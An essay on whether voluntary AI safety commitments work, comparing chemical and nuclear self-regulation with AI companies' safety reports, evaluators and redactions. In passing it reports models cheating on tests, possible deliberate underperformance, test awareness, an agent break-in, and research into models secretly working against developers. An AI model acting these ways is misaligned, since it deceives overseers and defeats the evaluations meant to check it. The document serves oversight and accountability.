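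The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Even on the smaller estimate, the programme saved $180 million a year.

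The likely reason for the difference is who is harmed. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers gain by copying safer methods from other members. Pollution mostly harms people outside the company. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary promises should work better on problems that hurt the company itself, such as stolen model weights or agents breaking into its own systems, than on dangers to outsiders, such as help with biological weapons.

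Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of the change on accidents. This gives some reason to doubt that the White House accord's outside auditors will make a large difference. However, accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a real improvement, and it didn't cover pollution.

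The programme may have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry began to regulate itself. This smaller effect is reasonable if the other firms had become safer, as the accident study suggests members had. But outsiders who took membership as a sign of lower pollution were probably mistaken.

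Some critics think Responsible Care was meant to stave off regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher who used the trade association's once-confidential documents to argue that it was a publicity effort. If so, it didn't work for long. By 2002, only a quarter of the programme went beyond what the law required, according to Quality Digest.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

The nuclear industry is the most encouraging example for supporters of voluntary promises. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends its own staff and experts from other utilities to inspect each plant and reports the results to the plant's chief executive.

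*Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that the typical nuclear plant ran at 63% of its capacity in the 1980s and 91% three decades after the Three Mile Island accident. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

Wallace is a former nuclear executive, and his figures don't separate INPO's effect from that of the decades of experience operators gained over the same period. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model is weaker evidence than a comparison with plants outside INPO. Researchers will have the same difficulty with AI if all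 the leading companies sign the same promises at once.

Unlike Responsible Care, INPO also had help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant down. INPO itself has no legal authority, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) explains. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), INPO also got two top executives at a plant owner fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

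Operators also had financial reasons to cooperate. A plant's INPO rating affects its insurance, and Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer plants are often more profitable.

AI companies resemble nuclear operators in some ways. Only a few are at the frontier, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. But government regulation limited competition between utilities, while AI companies compete for the same customers. The accord's auditors also report to the company's own board, and they have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to if the board ignores them. INPO's record is therefore decent evidence for peer review backed by a strong regulator, but poor evidence for the AI companies' current system without one.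 When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chairman wanted that body in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

Even INPO has some of the faults that critics see in AI companies' promises. Its plant reports are confidential. GAO found that the NRC decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, which left the public with less information. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer government inspections.

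Newer companies may not join. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one was in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026, though others said they might join. If most of them stay out, the established operators will keep paying for peer review while an accident at a start-up could still ruin the industry's reputation.

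## What evidence would show that a company's practice is adequate

Outsiders have to judge an AI company by how it tests and protects its models. AI companies don't have a useful safety record, because the worst disasters they are trying to prevent have never happened. Inspectors can judge a nuclear plant partly by its record, because emergency shutdowns and radiation doses are easy to count.

A company's practice is *adequate* if its testing and safeguards are good enough to justify its decision to release a model. How much testing that takes depends on the model. A few automated tests may be enough for one that transcribes meetings, but not for one that can troubleshoot virology experiments. Adequacy also depends on what the company knew when it decided, so releasing a powerful model untested is inadequate even if nothing goes wrong.

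A company with poor practice can still publish a polished report because it chooses the tests and writes up the results. It can describe an easy test in detail and leave out a hard one. Sometimes companies do this deliberately. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. But honest staff can also write a clear report about a test that measures the wrong thing.

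### How much a report tells the public

Evidence of good practice is useful only if it is more likely to appear when practice is good than when it is bad. A company's statement that it takes safety seriously is not useful evidence, because any company can write one.

In this made-up example, companies release 200 models, and their practice is adequate for half of them. An outsider who knows nothing else should put the chance that the practice is adequate for any given model at 50%.

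| What the outsider sees | Adequate cases (of 100) | Inadequate cases (of 100) | Chance that practice is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full report on time | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| No full report on time | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| An outside evaluator confirms the practice | 90 | 15 | 86% |
| The evaluator doesn't confirm it | 10 | 85 | 11% |

When a model has a full report on time, the outsider's confidence rises from 50% to 60%, because 90 of the 150 models with such a report are adequate cases. Confidence falls to 20% when a model has no such report, because only 10 of those 50 models are adequate cases.

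A missing safety report is stronger evidence of inadequate practice than a published report is of adequate practice. Most careless companies publish reports too, so a report is only one and a half times as common in adequate cases as in inadequate ones. A missing report is four times as common in inadequate cases, because careful companies already have the results and rarely fail to publish them. It is weaker evidence for minor updates, for which even a careful company may not write a full report.

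The evaluator's confirmation alone raises confidence to about 86%, because this evaluator seldom approves of bad practice. A report and a confirmation together raise it to 90%, if the evaluator's mistakes don't depend on whether the company published a report. If the evaluator only reads the report and agrees with it, the confirmation adds much less.

Laws like California's make the existence of a report less informative. Suppose companies now publish a report in 99% of cases where their practice is adequate and 95% of cases where it is inadequate. A report then raises a reader's confidence that the practice is adequate from 50% to just 51%, so readers have to rely on what the report contains.

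### What to look for in a safety report

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. A high score therefore makes bad practice harder to hide, but doesn't prove that a company's practice is adequate.

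Seven signs are worth looking for, and STREAM covers most of them.

The company should finish its tests before it decides to release the model. A good report gives the dates of the tests, the decision and the release, because "before launch" could mean that the last results arrived on the day of release. STREAM also requires the report to state how long people had to interpret the results before deployment. The first risky decision may come much earlier, when staff start using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose earlier in development. A separate report on internal use would help, and IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a standard format for one.

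Testers also have to make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call *elicitation*. A model may fail a task only because nobody gave it a web browser or enough time. Better tools and instructions can raise a model's scores to match those of a much larger model, according to research that McCaslin and colleagues cite. A good report describes the tools, instructions, number of attempts, time limits and any extra training, rather than saying only that the company used "custom fine-tuning".

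A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one way to check, which is to have AI review the model's reasoning during the tests. Doing this with GPT-5 helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't holding back. The review also caught the model cheating many times.

Even with good elicitation, a test that is too easy can fail to show that a new model is more capable. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a set of virology questions, the same as the older o1, so a reader could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. Each question in that version of the test had one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about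 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed the advice. OpenAI could still have warned readers that scores on the easier version might have reached their ceiling.

A company should test the version of the model that it releases. If it tests a different version, a good report estimates how far the two differ in ability. OpenAI did part of this for o1 by warning that the final product might perform differently from the near-final model it had tested. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* treats such caveats as a strength. The company should also test the model both with and without its safeguards, because the unprotected version, though expected to be more dangerous, doesn't always score higher. On two of OpenAI's tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored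 higher than the version without them.

Another sign is that the company set a threshold before testing. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer that tells an outside body, before the test, that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. Science undergraduates score 60%, so a model that does worse is unlikely to be an expert. A higher score wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it would require more tests. In a bad report, the company sets no threshold and decides only after seeing a score of 71% why it isn't worrying.

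Even when a company sets thresholds in advance, it may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed one. How it handles such cases is evidence of whether its practice is adequate. Anthropic couldn't show that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for weapons of mass destruction but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

A good report includes unfavourable results and any serious disagreement about how to interpret them. If a minority of the biologists who tested a model think it is dangerous, the published report should give their reasons, not just state that "experts concluded" it was safe. Publishing embarrassing results is useful evidence of careful practice because a careless company is less likely to look for them or to publish any it finds.

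A company should describe in detail the access it gave outside testers. Readers learn much more from "METR had three weeks with the model, saw its raw reasoning and tested a version without safeguards" than from "external experts tested the model".

The last sign is that the company updates the report after release, because users find new ways around safeguards and the company adds tools that make the model more capable. A good report has a dated list of changes. If a company has sold a model for a year and connected it to people's email without updating the report, the report no longer describes the current product.

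Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. A company can quickly add dates and thresholds to a report, but it can't easily fake three weeks of testing by a named outside tester who is free to deny it.

### How real reports compare

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they sent their draft scores to the companies and considered any objections. OpenAI's o3 report at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

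The most serious gap was in Google's report, which compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison overstates the model's relative performance. Without the experts' scores, readers would have seen a modest improvement over the previous Gemini but not that the model was performing at an expert level.

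None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a specific result that would have disproved the company's conclusion. The companies published them before STREAM existed, and they were among the most detailed reports of the time. But adding an example question takes almost no effort, and the company can black out the dangerous parts.

Two documents from 2026 show how the signs apply in practice: Meta's report on Muse Spark, and the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

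Meta presents its report as the evidence behind its launch decision. It published the unfavourable finding that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before Meta added safeguards, and explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable with them in place. The report also gives margins of error and a list of changes. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* warns that so much material can make readers confident before they have understood its limits, such as uncertainty about whether the model detected that it was being tested. Meta's conclusion also depends heavily on the safeguards, so its attempts to break them deserve more attention than the unprotected model's scores.

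Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026), which reviewed the argument, thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

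METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. So Anthropic reached the right conclusion, but lacked adequate support for it when it released the model.

By the seven signs, Meta's report does better than Anthropic's on results, though Meta had the easier task because researchers have more experience measuring knowledge of chemistry than the automation of research. Anthropic does well on outside access. It gave METR non-public material, and METR published its criticism and expected Anthropic to revise the section. Without that review, readers could not have found the miscounted answer.

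### Who pays the evaluators

In the made-up example, the evaluator approved only 15 of the 100 inadequate cases. If fear of losing its contract led it to approve 80, its approval would raise the outsider's confidence only from 50% to 53%. An evaluator's independence therefore matters about as much as its skill.

Some evaluators are government institutes, such as the British and American institutes that published a joint report on o1. Taxpayers fund them, so a company can't cut their budgets, but it can refuse to hand over a model where testing is voluntary. The institutes also answer to governments that want AI companies to invest in their countries. Some governments are trying to make evaluations easier to compare. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document their methods. The Singapore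 AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives evaluators step-by-step guidance on automated tests, including experiments in elicitation.

METR is a nonprofit and doesn't accept money from AI companies for its evaluations. It does accept free use of their models for research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this access is worth millions of dollars and that METR isn't independent of Anthropic in other ways either:

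- METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.
- It has received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic.
- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

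Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't remove its supervisors, and that an accountant with METR's social ties would probably have to decline the job.

The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look better than it is. But METR has published findings that a timid evaluator would have softened, including its criticism of Anthropic's survey and its investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. This is decent evidence that it doesn't approve whatever it sees. A harder test would come if METR thought Anthropic shouldn't release a model and billions of dollars of sales depended on the release.

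The auditors promised under the White House accord could be much weaker because, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she gains if companies have to hire accredited auditors, but the gap she describes is real. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is working on standards for such audits rather than auditing companies itself.

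Elon Musk has suggested that rivals should test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the skills and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a competitor examining an unreleased model. The arrangement might work if rivals only proposed tests and a neutral body ran them.

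### Evaluators inside the company

Unlike outsiders who have only the finished model, *embedded evaluators* can watch a model during training, check whether the company's monitoring covers everything it should, and ask the engineers about recent problems.

Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team of six METR employees in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

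In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

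Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm with far more staff than METR. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This answers part of Gyges's complaint about staffing. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose customers if it found that a leading model was unsafe. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

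OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

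Apollo's terms are unusually specific. It will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions.

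The rule about employees is the weakest part. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo has learned something no test would reveal, but OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. OpenAI could fairly object that an evaluator shouldn't publish office rumours, but Apollo could address this by asking for a second source.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic. OpenAI is giving evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each assessment needs, which is less access than an employee has. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, since the accord requires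 much less than Altman promised. Narrow access can also leave problems undetected. If OpenAI chooses which training run METR examines, METR can't find a problem in a different one.

### Who checks the evaluators

Readers can check an evaluator's work only if they can see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and companies can't get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra admits that METR didn't share its prompts or code in that investigation.

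Cotra also doubts that outsiders can "verify" much yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model would resist human control. For that risk, an evaluator can show that a company was careful but not that the model is safe. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions than check a company's claims one by one.

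Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and adds principles of its own. It has also published its own report on the model GPT-5.5, separately from the developer's. Publishing separately is a simple way to stop a company from quoting only the favorable part of a finding. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their business relationships before they start and that an independent party review the quality of their work.

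Someone could also measure how often an evaluator misses faults. For example, a regulator might have a company plant 20 faults in its test records and logs, such as a deleted result or a monitor switched off for a day, without telling the evaluator where they are. If the evaluator found 17, it would have missed 15%. Nobody currently knows this rate for any evaluator, so the public can't tell how far to trust a favourable report.

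Even an excellent evaluator may have no power over the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, including a requirement to fix the faults they find. Under the current arrangements, evaluators influence companies mainly by publishing their findings, so their influence depends on the rules on redaction.

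### What companies have good reason to withhold

Companies say they keep details out of their reports mainly because the details could help someone misuse the model, get past the company's security, or compete with the company.

Misuse is the strongest reason for withholding details and the easiest to deal with. A reader doesn't need the steps for making a pathogen more infectious to judge whether a test was hard. Under STREAM, a company can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes a similar division for biology, in which companies would publish their main findings and the limits of their studies, share detailed methods with a trusted network, and keep specific weaknesses in a model private.

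If a company publishes the exact phrases that get past its filters, people will use them. It can instead publish how many hours the testers spent and how often they succeeded, and give the phrases to someone who can confirm that they no longer work.

An outside reviewer can also judge whether the public version of a report is a fair summary. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review covered the redactions (METR, 2026). The review of Anthropic's report on automated research was narrower. Anthropic relied on internal tests and surveys that it only summarised, and METR acknowledges in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it didn't check whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

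Some redactions do little harm. Readers worried about what was cut from METR's report on GPT-5, including details of the assurances OpenAI had given. Sato, replying for METR, listed what was missing and said none of it had affected the conclusions. A list like this takes a few minutes to write, and any company could allow one.

Trade secrets are the hardest case because the information rivals most want can also be the best evidence about risk. If Anthropic's models have doubled the speed of its research, for example, both the public and its competitors have good reason to want the details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. Anthropic has a stronger argument for secrecy than an ordinary company would, since helping rivals build more capable models faster could itself increase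 risk. But secrecy also hides methods that could make rivals safer. Cotra finds that researchers at AI companies read one another's reports to learn how to train and monitor models, and that the reports are rarely detailed enough to help.

A company could publish how it monitors its models and withhold how it makes them more capable. If one piece of evidence reveals both, the company could agree to publish it later. A figure that would help a competitor in November would probably help much less by the following summer, when the competitor has a newer model, and outside scientists could then check whether METR had interpreted the figure correctly. The company should set the publication date when it makes the redaction, before it knows whether the evidence will still look convincing by then.
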